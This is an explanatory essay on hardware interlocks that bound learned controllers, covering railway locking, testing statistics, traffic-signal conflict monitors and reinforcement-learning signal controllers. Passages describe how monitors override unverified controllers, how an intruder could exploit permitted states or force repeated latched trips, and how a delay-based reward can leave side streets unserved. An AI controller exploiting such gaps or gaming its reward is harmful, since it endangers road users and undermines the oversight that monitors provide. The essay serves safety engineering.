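# Independent hardware interlocks as a way to bound learned controllers

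## What is a safety interlock, and why put one around a learned controller?

A safety interlock physically prevents or ends a forbidden state, whatever the main controller commands. In a traffic signal cabinet, the interlock is the signal monitor, a separate device that forces the lights to flash if conflicting approaches show green at the same time. Railway engineers were building interlocks by the 1840s.

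Interlocks matter again because more and more machinery runs on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can yet prove that a large learned controller will act safely in every situation it meets, and a few months of testing gives much less assurance than one would hope. With an interlock, engineers can leave the controller unproven and instead prove something about a much smaller device that can overrule it.

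### The control loop and its protection

Automatic control runs in a loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the parts as sensors that measure, a controller, actuators such as valves, breakers, switches and motors, and the communication between them. The controller reads the sensors, compares the readings with set points (the values the process should hold) and sends commands to the actuators. Those commands and outside disturbances change the process, and the new readings start the next pass. At an intersection, the sensors are vehicle detectors, the controller is a timing computer, the actuators are the switches that feed the lamps, and the controlled process is traffic.

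A learned controller is the middle stage of this loop. It may be a small neural network with a dozen numeric inputs, or a chain of models that turns camera images into steering commands.

Protection adds a monitor, which checks the state or outputs of the system and determines whether to intervene. A demand is an occasion on which the monitor must act to prevent harm. A trip is an intervention that forces the system into its safe state, a condition in which an operator can leave it without serious harm, such as traffic lights flashing red at an intersection. Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft at cruising height, for example, cannot just stop, so it needs a fallback controller, which is a simple, verified controller that takes over when the monitor removes control from the main one, as in the Simplex architecture. "Verified" means that someone has shown, by proof or by exhaustive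 checking, that the controller meets a written specification.

### Levers that lock each other

The railway interlock is a useful example because every part of it is visible. Early switchmen walked from switch to switch. Railways then brought the levers together in one cabin, which saved labour but made it dangerously easy to pull the wrong one. *Principles of Interlocking* explains that most of the possible ways to operate the levers were useless and many were dangerous.

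In 1843, at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London, Charles Hutton Gregory gathered the signal chains into a frame of foot stirrups. Pressing one stirrup pushed a bar that blocked others, so the switchman could not give two conflicting signals at once. This mechanism did not include the switches. Engineers first tried to include them by coupling each switch to its signal so that the two moved together, but sometimes the signal moved and the switch did not. Rapier (1874), in *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, therefore distinguished "connected" from "interlocked". With interlocking, a signal cannot begin to clear until the switches it depends on have finished moving, and those switches cannot begin to move until every signal concerned is back at danger. An installation of 1852 did this with a flat bar that moved with the switch. When the switch lay correctly, a hole in the bar lined up with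 the signal rod and let it pass through. Otherwise, the bar blocked the rod.

Later frames did the same for many levers with notched blades and sliding bars. Pulling one lever pushes a bar sideways into the notches of others, which then cannot move. The designer writes the rules on a locking sheet. *Principles of Interlocking* gives a four-line sheet for a simple junction with four signal levers and one switch lever. Five levers with two positions each have 32 combinations, and the sheet allows six of these: all signals at stop with the switch either way, or exactly one signal cleared with the switch set to match. A person can check all 32 by hand in a few minutes. The check holds whether the signalman is brilliant, drunk or malicious, because the frame works the same way regardless of why he pulls a lever.

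The physical interlocks were less perfect than their design on paper. Rapier reported that after a few years of service, wear opened gaps between locks and levers, so that levers were often imperfectly locked, and that signalmen had enough leverage to damage the parts. Designers responded by locking the small spring catch that holds each lever in place, where signalmen could apply much less force.

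Parliament eventually put the principle into law. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* gave the Board of Trade power to require the interlocking of points (switches) and signals, and to require brakes on passenger trains that would apply themselves if their continuous action failed. The brake rule is an early case of a safe state by default, because a broken brake connection stops the train.

### How much testing would be enough?

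Testing alone can't practically show that a learned controller is good enough to run without an interlock, because the trial would have to be too long.

Suppose a controller runs for T hours without a failure, and that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of such a run is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3. So T hours without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a rate below one failure in ten million hours would take 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years for a single unit running continuously.

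*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these requirements for engineers who work with IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions. The table below gives the paper's figures in hours and adds the equivalent in years.

| Failure rate to support, per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Years on one unit | Clean hours for 99% confidence |
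|---|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 460,000 |
| below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 4.6 million |
| below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 46 million |
| below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 460 million |

Ten thousand units running day and night together run for about 88 million hours a year. Even if they met a target of one failure in ten million hours, they would produce eight or nine failures a year.

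Two papers from 1993 made the problem famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used the word ultrareliability for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their example was stricter than the one above. It required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

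They also asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Engineers often estimate the reliability of a program's latest version by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. On that curve, reaching the mission target would require removing 23 bugs, and at ten inputs a second the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

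*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches much the same conclusion through a Bayesian argument. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, t hours without failure give only even odds of another t hours without failure. To get even odds on a billion failure-free hours, that observer must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the wait, but the confidence would then rest on that belief, which someone would have to justify.

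Computing has become far cheaper since then, and simulators can run many test hours at once. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this had moved the limits. The doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the oracle, the part of a test set-up that checks whether each response was right. They also denied ever proposing one numerical limit for all software. What can be claimed depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it.

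For learned controllers, the biggest problem is probably the calculation's assumptions. It holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two must be identical, not just similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode. The input combination that opens this mode never appears in the software's service record, but a new user's equipment occasionally sends it, and the critical function fails each time. The inputs from a road network change whenever a school opens or a lane closes. Retraining raises a second problem, because the hours without failure were recorded on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point earlier about ordinary bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in it was another long run without failure.

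A few thousand hours of testing can still show that a controller is fairly reliable, which is useful.

### Resting the safety claim on the simple part

Suppose a learned controller commands something forbidden no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the interlock misses no more than one demand in 10,000. If those two failures are independent, harm occurs at no more than 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same target as before, but these two rates are practical to test. By the rule of three, establishing the controller's rate with 95% confidence takes 3,000 hours without a forbidden command, or about four months. Establishing the interlock's rate with the same confidence takes 30,000 demands without a miss, which a test bench running one every ten seconds finishes in three and a half days. Both claims then hold together with at least 90% confidence.

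An interlock is easier to test than a controller because its failures are measured differently. A controller acts all the time, so its failures are measured per hour. A protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so, as Littlewood and Strigini note, probability of failure on demand is a suitable measure, and testers can stage thousands of demands.

The calculation assumes that the controller and its protection fail independently. A common-cause failure, one event that disables both, makes the multiplication invalid. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can establish independence at these levels by experiment either, so designers have to argue for it from how the two parts are built. The calculation also requires the staged demands to resemble the ones the controller will actually produce.

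A simple device is easier to test, but the stronger argument for it is that an engineer can check every case rather than a sample. The locking sheet shows that this is possible when there are few enough rules and states. Verification also needs a specification, which is the hardest part for learned controllers, because people tend to train a controller when they cannot write down what good behaviour is. An interlock's specification can be as short as "these two greens must never show together".

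An interlock is easier to verify if it is simple, whether or not it is built in hardware. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the advice to "build it in hardware instead", because a hardware device that performs an equally complicated function may be just as hard to validate. Their view of proof was also more pessimistic than the argument above. In 1993 they wrote that proof might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood software problems, but that it did not yet do so for any. A proof applies to a description of the device, and the device can differ from that description, as the worn railway locks did. By 2011 they found the proof tools much better, but complained that no one was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Verifying a simple interlock therefore leaves some uncertainty, but it rests the safety claim on a device people can inspect,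 whereas they mostly cannot inspect a large learned controller.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for machines such as cars and drones that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Tools can already verify some neural networks. One method computes every state that a network and its vehicle can reach from a given set of starting states, and researchers have used it on an emergency braking controller trained by trial and error. Such results hold only for the stated inputs and vehicle model. The paper describes complete verification of a realistic chain from camera to action as still "out of reach", so it recommends runtime assurance, which keeps the system safe during operation by monitoring the unverified component and overriding it when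 necessary. The paper calls this separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitored conditions hold.

The paper argues a position, reports no experiments, and acknowledges the limits of monitors. Engineers often have to set a monitor's thresholds by testing, which provides evidence but no guarantee that they are right. Some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on the future or on quantities that no sensor measures. The worst problem is that a monitor may rely on a learned model to perceive its surroundings. If that model misses a pedestrian, the car can still hit them even when every later step of reasoning is formally correct. A signal monitor has an easier task because it reads voltages on lamp circuits.

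### Safety and availability

An interlock with a safe state prevents harm by interrupting service, so it improves safety but reduces availability. The two need separate measures. Availability is the natural measure for an airline reservation system or a telephone exchange, because the loss grows with the time out of service. For an emergency shutdown system, the relevant measure is failure on demand.

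A learned controller that provokes a trip every hour may be safe, in the narrow sense that the interlock covers, but unfit for use. An intersection that flashes red all day, for example, shows no conflicting greens but moves traffic badly. The monitor can also cause trips that aren't needed, called nuisance trips. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a chemical reactor whose temperature sensor briefly reports a spike that never happened, so the protection system opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling although the reaction is proceeding normally. A more sensitive monitor will generally produce more nuisance trips.

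The trade works only where stopping is harmless. In air traffic control, losing service is itself a hazard, and the pattern of outages matters as well as the total downtime. Littlewood and Strigini judged that rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones.

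## How does a traffic signal cabinet prevent conflicting greens?

The cabinet ends conflicting greens within about half a second rather than preventing them. The signal monitor reads the voltage on every lamp circuit where power leaves for the street, and compares the lit channels with a table of pairs allowed to be lit together. If a forbidden pair stays lit, a relay in the monitor opens, which cuts power to the switches that feed the lamps, and a separate flasher takes over.

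The figures below come mainly from the *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard v02.03* (2022), a working draft by AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, the US associations of state highway officials, transportation engineers and electrical manufacturers. The three bodies published the adopted version, v02.02, in March 2019, according to ITE's *ITS Cabinet (ATC 5301 V02)*. Caltrans, California's transport department, still bases its *Transportation Electrical Equipment Specifications* (2025) on that version. Many American intersections use cabinets that follow an older standard, NEMA TS 2. Those cabinets work on the same principle, but individual limits may differ by some milliseconds.

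### From the timing computer to the lamps

The timing computer sends digital messages along a cable to an interface unit, which turns each instruction into a low-voltage signal on one of its pins. The signal goes to a switch pack, a plug-in module with six solid-state switches. A channel is the set of red, yellow and green lamps that controls one movement, such as northbound through traffic. Each color has its own switch, so one pack serves two channels. When a switch conducts, 120-volt mains power flows through it to the lamps.

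A fault can occur anywhere along this path. The software may have a bug, an interface pin may stick, or a switch may fail in the conducting state and stay on regardless of its input. A check inside the timing computer would, at best, catch only the software bug. The monitor therefore takes its readings at the end of the path. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) explains in its training material that output power goes to both the signal heads and the cabinet's monitoring function.

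In the draft's design, each switch pack has a sense terminal for every output. The switch pack samples the voltage at least 1,920 times a second and averages it over two mains cycles, or about 33 milliseconds. The monitor collects the readings over a second cable, which the timing computer does not use. This saves a lot of wiring, but it puts the measuring circuit in the same module as the switch it measures, so one damaged module could in principle hold a green on and misreport it. As partial protection, a switch pack that detects an internal malfunction must turn all its outputs off, and the monitor trips if a switch pack stops replying for more than 300 milliseconds.

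AASHTO, ITE, and NEMA set two voltage rules for when the monitor counts a lamp as lit. For most checks, including the one for conflicts, a lamp counts as on above 25 volts and off below 15. For the check that every channel is showing something, it counts as on only above 70 volts and off below 50. A green lamp at 40 volts therefore counts as on in the conflict check and off in the check for dark signals, which makes the monitor more likely to trip in both cases.

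Voltage at the terminal shows the switch is on, but the lamp may still be dark. A broken wire under the road, for example, stops the current but leaves the voltage. The switch packs also measure current, so the monitor can trip when either is missing.

### The table of permitted pairs

The monitor covers up to 32 channels, which make 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. The table holds one bit for each pair, which is 1 if the two channels may be active together and 0 if not. A channel counts as active when its green, walk or yellow signal is on. Yellow counts because traffic may still be entering the intersection.

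At a simple crossroads with one channel for each direction of travel, the northbound-southbound and eastbound-westbound pairs each get a 1, and the other four pairs get a 0. Seven of the 16 possible on-off combinations pass: no channel active, any one channel alone, or either pair of opposing directions.

This is the electrical counterpart of the railway locking sheet, and it scales well. Thirty-two channels have more than four billion on-off combinations, but 496 entries, one for each pair of channels, are enough to determine which combinations are allowed, because any forbidden combination contains at least one forbidden pair. An engineer can read 496 entries in an afternoon, and most intersections use far fewer channels.

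Every entry starts at 0, so a blank table forbids every pair of channels. If an engineer forgets to permit a pair, the intersection goes into flashing operation the first time the two channels run together, and someone comes to fix it. The dangerous mistake is a 1 in the wrong place, because the monitor will then allow that conflict indefinitely.

Older monitors hold the table in hardware, for example as wire links on a plug-in card. ATS Traffic's *Cabinet Monitor Unit for ITS Cabinets*, a supplier's datasheet, lists jumpers, diodes and DIP switches (rows of tiny manual switches) as the methods the memory key replaced. The key is a removable memory device in a socket on the monitor's front panel. The monitor can read the key but not write to it, so changing an entry requires a separate key writer. A 16-bit check value detects corrupted data. If the monitor cannot read the key correctly, or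 if the key is missing while the cabinet's front door is shut, the monitor forces flashing operation. Caltrans also requires a second key in the cabinet drawer.

The same key turns many of the other checks on or off for each channel. The conflict check has no such setting, so the only way an agency can disable it between two channels is to permit the pair.

### The relay and the flasher

The monitor acts through a single relay. In normal operation, current in the relay's coil holds its contacts closed. When the monitor detects a fault, it cuts the current and the contacts open within 30 milliseconds. They also open if the monitor loses power, and removing the monitor from its slot breaks the circuit too. The railway brakes of the 1889 Act worked on the same principle.

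The main contactor then opens, cutting lamp power to all the switch packs. Flash transfer relays disconnect the lamps from the switch packs and connect them to the flasher. Cutting the power is essential because no command can turn off a switch that has failed in the conducting state.

The transfer relays may go months without moving and must then work at once. Caltrans requires eight of them in sealed metal cans filled with dry nitrogen to keep the contacts from corroding. Plug-in blocks set the colour that each channel flashes. California's cabinets leave the factory with red blocks on the first twelve channels, so a technician has to swap them to make the main street flash yellow.

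The flasher is the same model as the switch pack, but its slot puts it into flashing mode. If one of its outputs stops flashing for more than 2.6 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm but does not trip, because there is no further fallback.

### What the monitor checks, and how quickly

AASHTO, ITE, and NEMA require the monitor to catch other faults as well as conflicting greens. The table lists the main checks. "Latched" means the fault persists after its cause is gone, until someone resets the monitor.

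| Fault | Must not trip | Must trip | Latched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting channels active together | under 200 ms | 500 ms or more | yes |
| Two colours lit on one channel | under 200 ms | 450 ms or more | yes |
| No colour lit on a channel | under 1,200 ms | 1,500 ms or more | yes |
| Lamps differ from the state the timing computer reports | under 1,400 ms | 1,600 ms or more | yes |
| Yellow too short | – | under 2.7 s (± 0.1 s) | yes |
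| Yellow plus all-red too short before a conflicting green | – | under 2.7 s (± 0.1 s) | yes |
| No message from the timing computer | – | over 600 ms | third time in 24 hours |
| No reply from a switch pack | – | over 300 ms | third time in 24 hours |
| 24-volt supply down to 18 volts or less | 200 ms or less | 500 ms or more | yes |
| Mains supply below about 82 volts | – | over 700 ms (± 100 ms) | no |

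The time limits are generally shorter for more dangerous faults. Conflicting greens can send two streams of traffic into the same space, so the monitor has to act within half a second. A dark approach is also hazardous, but it doesn't wrongly signal drivers to go, and the monitor may wait three times as long. The comparison with the timing computer's report has the longest limit, perhaps because the report arrives by message and can lag behind the lamps.

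The monitor checks the length of each yellow only after it has ended. It trips if the yellow was too short, and separately reports a yellow under 100 milliseconds as skipped. The minimum is 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second covers about 40 metres. Faster roads need a longer yellow, but the monitor applies the same minimum everywhere.

The second clearance check, which covers yellow plus all-red, guarantees a gap before the conflicting green even if an agency has turned off the yellow check for a channel. When the yellow check is on, the second check is redundant, because if the yellow lasts at least 2.7 seconds, yellow plus all-red must too.

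The timing computer must also keep sending messages. If they stop for more than 600 milliseconds, the monitor starts flashing operation, because a computer that has stopped communicating may also have stopped controlling the lamps properly. After each of the first two such failures in 24 hours, the signal recovers by itself once at least one message has arrived in each of ten consecutive 100-millisecond intervals. The third failure latches, which means the signal no longer recovers by itself. A power cut clears the latch but leaves the count at two, so the next failure latches again.

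The timing computer can also put the intersection into flash by sending a command, and may choose whether the fault latches.

### A green that sticks

Suppose the switch that powers the eastbound green light fails in the conducting state while that light is on. Nobody notices at first, because the light is supposed to be on.

Suppose the timing computer commands the eastbound signal to change from green to a four-second yellow, but the green lamp stays lit when the yellow comes on. Two colours are showing on one channel, so the monitor must trip within 450 milliseconds. The northbound signal is still red then, so the monitor catches the fault before any conflict appears.

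An agency can use the key to turn that check off. In that case, the monitor next compares the lamps with the timing computer's report, which shows the eastbound green as off. The monitor trips between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds after time zero, while northbound traffic still has a red light.

Now suppose the agency has turned off both checks for this channel. The yellow ends at four seconds and the all-red interval at five, when the northbound signal turns green. Eastbound and northbound are a forbidden pair, so the conflict clock starts. The monitor may trip from 5.2 seconds and must trip by 5.5. An eastbound car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 3 metres between the start of the conflict and the earliest permitted trip, and 7.5 metres by the latest. If the relay contacts take another 30 milliseconds to open, the car covers 45 centimetres more, plus the distance it travels during any delay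 from the larger relays.

Half a second of conflicting greens is a small risk for northbound drivers who were waiting at the red, because they have barely lifted a foot from the brake by then. The greater danger is a northbound car that arrives at speed just as its light turns green.

The interlock ends the false signal, but drivers still have to respond to the flashing lights. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, the eastbound driver travels 15 metres before braking and another 22.5 metres while braking, so the car needs 37.5 metres to stop after the driver sees the flashing red. A driver closer than that to the stop line will enter the intersection anyway.

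### Why each limit is a band

The draft allows a monitor either to trip or not to trip on a conflict that lasts between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The two limits serve different purposes.

The lower end prevents nuisance trips by making the monitor ignore anything shorter than 200 milliseconds. Lamp wires often run side by side for long distances, and a lightning surge or a dip in the mains can briefly put a voltage on a wire that should be dead. Even a normal change of colour can trip a very fast monitor. A switch takes up to half a mains cycle to turn off, and each reading averages the voltage over 33 milliseconds, so a single reading can include the end of one colour and the beginning of the next. The upper end limits how long drivers can see a real conflict.

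The two limits are set apart because no device measures time perfectly. The monitor receives a lamp's voltage reading only after a switch pack has averaged the voltage and replied to a request, so two properly working monitors will time the same conflict slightly differently. If the draft set a single limit of 350 milliseconds, a tester could not fairly judge a monitor that tripped at 345 or 355. With two limits, the tester applies a conflict for 190 milliseconds and expects no trip, then applies one for 510 and expects a trip. Manufacturers can aim for the middle of the range, which leaves a margin of about 150 milliseconds on either side.

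The voltage limits leave a band between them for the same reason. Between 15 and 25 volts, a monitor may treat a lamp as either lit or unlit.

### Why some faults need a reset

When the monitor trips, the contactor opens and cuts power to the stuck switch. The switch's green lamp goes dark, so the monitor no longer detects a conflict. If the monitor then returned the intersection to normal operation, the timing computer would run the cycle again, the same two greens would show for up to half a second, and the monitor would trip again. This could happen dozens of times an hour. Latching the fault prevents this by keeping the lights flashing until a person comes to reset the monitor and, ideally, find the broken switch.

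AASHTO, ITE, and NEMA require a deliberate reset to clear a conflict. A technician presses a button on the front panel or uses a test input, and cutting the power does not clear the fault. Each press resets the monitor only once, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot disable it. Indicator lights on the panel show which check tripped. After a conflict, the monitor also reports any lamp whose state did not match the timing computer's command, which helps the technician tell a faulty switch from a programming error.

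Some faults clear by themselves. When power returns after a mains failure, nothing in the cabinet needs repair, so no technician has to visit. The monitor holds the intersection in flash for a set period of 6 to 16 seconds and then lets the normal cycle begin. It does not declare new faults during that period, which gives the power supplies and the timing computer time to start.

### Checking the monitor itself

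The monitor has its own microprocessor and program, so it can fail like any computer. Under the draft, the monitor tests its working memory at power-up by writing patterns and reading them back. It also compares its stored program with a check value at start-up and keeps doing so during operation, at a rate of at least 1,024 bits per second.

A frozen processor cannot test itself, so an independent circuit monitors it. The processor must change the signal it sends to this circuit at least every 50 milliseconds. If the signal doesn't change for 500 milliseconds, the circuit forces a latched fault, which a power cut can clear. The circuit is far simpler than the processor, but it confirms only that the processor is still running, so it would not detect a program that runs smoothly but reaches the wrong answer.

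Technicians can also upgrade the monitor's own program through a port on the front panel. The draft specifies an Ethernet connection there for a personal computer or a network.

### What the US manual requires

The cabinet standard describes equipment, while the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the U.S. federal rulebook for signs and signals, sets the rules for what drivers see. California publishes its own edition, in which the relevant chapter is Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026).

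Every traffic signal must have an independent flasher, plus a manual switch and a conflict monitor circuit that can each start the flashing mode. Turning off or removing the timing computer, the monitor or both must not end the flashing. This rule improves safety and also lets a technician replace either device while the intersection keeps flashing.

In flashing operation, all greens go dark, except a single green arrow that is always lit for a movement with no conflicts. The main street should flash yellow and the other approaches red, unless every approach flashes red. Two approaches may both flash yellow only if they do not conflict. The lamps flash 50 to 60 times a minute and stay lit for between half and two-thirds of each flash. The cabinet draft allows the lit period to vary by 5% around one half, so a flasher lit for slightly less than half of each flash could satisfy the draft but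 break the manual's rule.

Caltrans treats scheduled changes to flashing operation differently from trips. A scheduled change, such as one late at night, must come at a suitable point in the cycle, and no green may turn red without a yellow first. A trip can happen at any time and needs no yellow, which would have to come from equipment that may have just failed. A driver 30 metres from the stop line at 15 metres per second may therefore see a green turn straight to flashing red, too late to stop, so even a nuisance trip carries a small risk.

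When a signal leaves flash after flashing red on every approach, it shows steady red on all of them, for a recommended six seconds or more, before the main street gets its green. Drivers have been taking turns as at a four-way stop, and the steady red gives them time to clear the intersection.

The requirement is weaker for temporary signals, such as those at roadworks. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) explains how the manual's 2009 edition applies to them. A conflict monitor is recommended, but a highway agency can decide that other means are adequate, including a flagger on site who can step in when something goes wrong. The agency must then be able to defend that decision if someone sues.

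European manufacturers usually build the monitor into the controller, on its own circuits, instead of supplying it as a separate plug-in unit, and flashing red is not the usual fallback at road junctions. British signals generally go dark after a conflict, and German ones go dark or flash yellow towards the side road. Drivers then follow priority signs or give way to one another, so the safe state depends partly on signs and drivers' habits.

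### From conflict monitor to cabinet monitor

The device has gained functions and a new name since the 1970s, when NEMA's TS 1 standard called it a conflict monitor. Its main job then was to check for forbidden combinations of signals. In 1992, TS 2 introduced the malfunction management unit, which also timed the clearance intervals and checked that the controller was still communicating. The current US manual uses both names for the same requirement.

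The name "cabinet monitor unit" is used in a newer family of cabinets, first standardized in 2006. USDOT's *Understanding User Needs for Transportation Field Cabinet Systems Using ATC 5301 v02* gives 28 monitored channels for that version and 32 for its successor. The switch from incandescent bulbs to LED signals, which draw far less power, prompted much of the revision. ITE lists precise measurement of lamp current among the new design's main features, because it can identify a single failed signal head or a wiring fault.

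With each step the monitor has exchanged more data with the timing computer. An old conflict monitor needed only voltages on wires from the computer. The newer one compares the lamps with the computer's report, which finds faults that voltages alone would not reveal. The computer can also change what the monitor checks by selecting one of four lists that an engineer has written to the memory key in advance. Each list exempts chosen channels from the missing-signal check, so that an agency can leave some signals dark on purpose. The computer cannot use the monitor to rewrite the key or the table of permitted pairs.

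## What does the signal monitor bound when the timing logic is faulty, hostile or learned?

The signal monitor limits which lights can show together and how short a yellow can be. It applies the same limits whether a stuck switch, an intruder or a badly trained neural network causes the violation. The timing computer makes every other timing decision, and some of those decisions can also do harm.

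### A hostile controller in Michigan

A controller that an attacker is using to cause harm is a harder test than a random fault. Ghena, Beyer and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran that test in *Green Lights Forever* (2014), with the help of a Michigan road agency that operates just under a hundred signals. They took control of the timing computer at a working T-junction and changed its lights on command. The agency's signal monitors stored their tables of permitted pairs as wire links on a circuit board, which no software could change.

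When commands produced conflicting greens or yellows, or a yellow or red that was too short, the monitor switched the junction to flashing operation, with yellow on the main road and red on the side road. The team concluded that the danger would have been far greater without the monitors.

But an intruder could still do a lot of harm using only permitted states. Red on every approach is permitted, and so is a green too short to clear the queue. An intruder could give one car green lights across town or hold an ambulance at a series of reds. Small shifts in timing between neighbouring junctions would be hard to notice because the congestion they caused would look like ordinary bad management. An intruder could also waste money through bad timing. The paper cites a Boston study which estimated that retiming 60 intersections in one district could save $1.2 million a year in people's time, safety,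 emissions and energy.

An intruder can also exploit the safe state by commanding a forbidden combination, which trips the monitor. Because the fault latches until a crew resets it, signals can go out of service faster than crews can restore them. If an agency has 100 signals and two crews, and each visit takes an hour including the drive, restoring them all takes 50 hours. The attacker can start again at once unless someone has cut the network connection.

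According to Ghena and colleagues, a protective device of this kind must reliably detect when the controller is commanding an unsafe state and be able to override the controller. Both requirements are met for conflicting greens because an engineer can list the forbidden pairs in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for congestion.

### What a learned signal controller decides

A learned signal controller is built around a policy, a function that takes a description of the traffic and returns the next signal setting. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter, 2025) describes a fairly typical controller, tested in a simulation of a real corridor with seven intersections.

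The policy at each intersection observes how long each current green has lasted and the number of vehicles in each lane, counted back to the previous intersection. In practice, counting the vehicles requires cameras or vehicles that report their position.

The policy's choices follow the layout of American controllers, which divide an intersection's traffic into eight phases. A phase is the right of way for one movement, such as a left turn from the main street. Phases 1 to 4 form one "ring" and phases 5 to 8 another, and one phase from each ring runs at a time. A "barrier" keeps main-street phases from running alongside side-street phases. Eight phases make 28 pairs, of which the rings and barrier permit only eight. Once a green has passed its minimum length, the policy picks one of these eight pairs every second, either keeping the current pair or switching to another.

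The reward is the negative of the delay of all vehicles on the approaches. During training, an algorithm runs the policy through many simulated hours and adjusts the network so that choices followed by less delay become more likely. The trained policies cut travel time along the corridor by 2% in the main direction and 24% in the other, compared with a model of the conventional control then in use.

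Gains like these are common in simulation, but they depend on the traffic resembling the training traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11% to 31% less delay than well-tuned conventional control at one intersection. The advantage shrank when vehicles' origins and destinations differed substantially from those in training.

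A reward based on delay has no term for collisions. The policy avoids conflicting greens only because its designers left them out of the list of choices. The reward can also favour keeping a car waiting on a side street. Suppose serving that car would delay 20 cars on the main street by 10 seconds each, or 200 vehicle-seconds in total. If the reward counts total delay, serving the car improves it only if the car would otherwise wait more than another 200 seconds. On a busy road, another 20 cars may always be coming, so the policy may never serve the side street.

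The reward often leaves out pedestrians. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier learned controllers for optimizing vehicle traffic and neglecting pedestrians. Its policy for eight signals, trained on both, cut average pedestrian waits by up to 67% compared with fixed timings.

### Three layers between the policy and the lamps

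A learned policy's choice can pass through three layers of protection before it reaches the street: a mask on the policy's choices, the timing rules in the controller's firmware, and the signal monitor.

The policy's network scores each possible action, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Masking first replaces the score of every illegal action with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. In the design by Kwesiga and colleagues, the only legal action during a minimum green, a yellow or an all-red interval is to keep the current phase. Masking is a simple form of what theorists call shielding. It does not reduce service to traffic, because the policy goes straight to a legal choice. But the mask runs in the same software as the policy, so a single bug or intruder can defeat both.

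When the policy can only request a phase, the timing rules in the timing computer's firmware control the change to it. In *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) connected outside software to a commercial American controller in a laboratory cabinet, with simulated traffic and no lamps. (Hardware-in-the-loop means running real equipment against a simulation or inside a test set-up.) The software requested phases, and the controller ran three seconds of yellow and two seconds of all-red before each new green. The software dropped any new command until the controller had finished the change, so it could not shorten either interval by sending requests more often.

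Zhang and colleagues also added a software table of conflicting phases, modelled on the signal monitor. The paper defines a 1 in this table as a conflict, but the printed table has a 1 at exactly the eight pairs that may run together, so as printed it would forbid every legal pair and allow the other 20. The error is probably only in the paper, since the tests ran legal pairs without trouble, but an engineer could easily make the same mistake in code, particularly because a 1 in the signal monitor's table means "permitted". A separate device with its own table would catch that mistake and set the signals flashing within half a second.

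The signal monitor reads the voltage on the lamp circuits, while the mask and the timing rules act on what software requests. The monitor therefore also catches faults that arise after the request, such as a stuck switch. Its response is the crudest of the three because it can only take the whole intersection out of normal service. If the mask and the timing rules work, a learned policy should almost never cause a trip, so the agency can infer from a trip that something else has broken.

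The Michigan intruders changed settings inside the timing computer. An attacker with that access can rewrite the timing rules. A mask further upstream doesn't help because the attacker doesn't need the policy, so only the monitor still limits what the attacker can do.

### Which layers real installations keep

In most installations on real streets, the learned part has a narrow role. *FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run at 22 intersections in two cities. A fixed rule chooses the phase with the most waiting vehicles, and a neural network sets only the length of the green. The software then clips that length to a permitted range, whose lower end is the time a pedestrian needs to cross. The paper reports efficiency gains of up to 48% over expert-designed timings.

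A September 2026 test of the same system added a stage that repairs bad sensor data before the system receives it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, installed four roadside radars at a working intersection, with a small roadside computer, a server running the learned models and a commercial signal controller. The server sent each recommendation back to the roadside computer, which checked the phase number and timing limits before passing it to the signal controller. The controller still enforced its own phase and timing rules.

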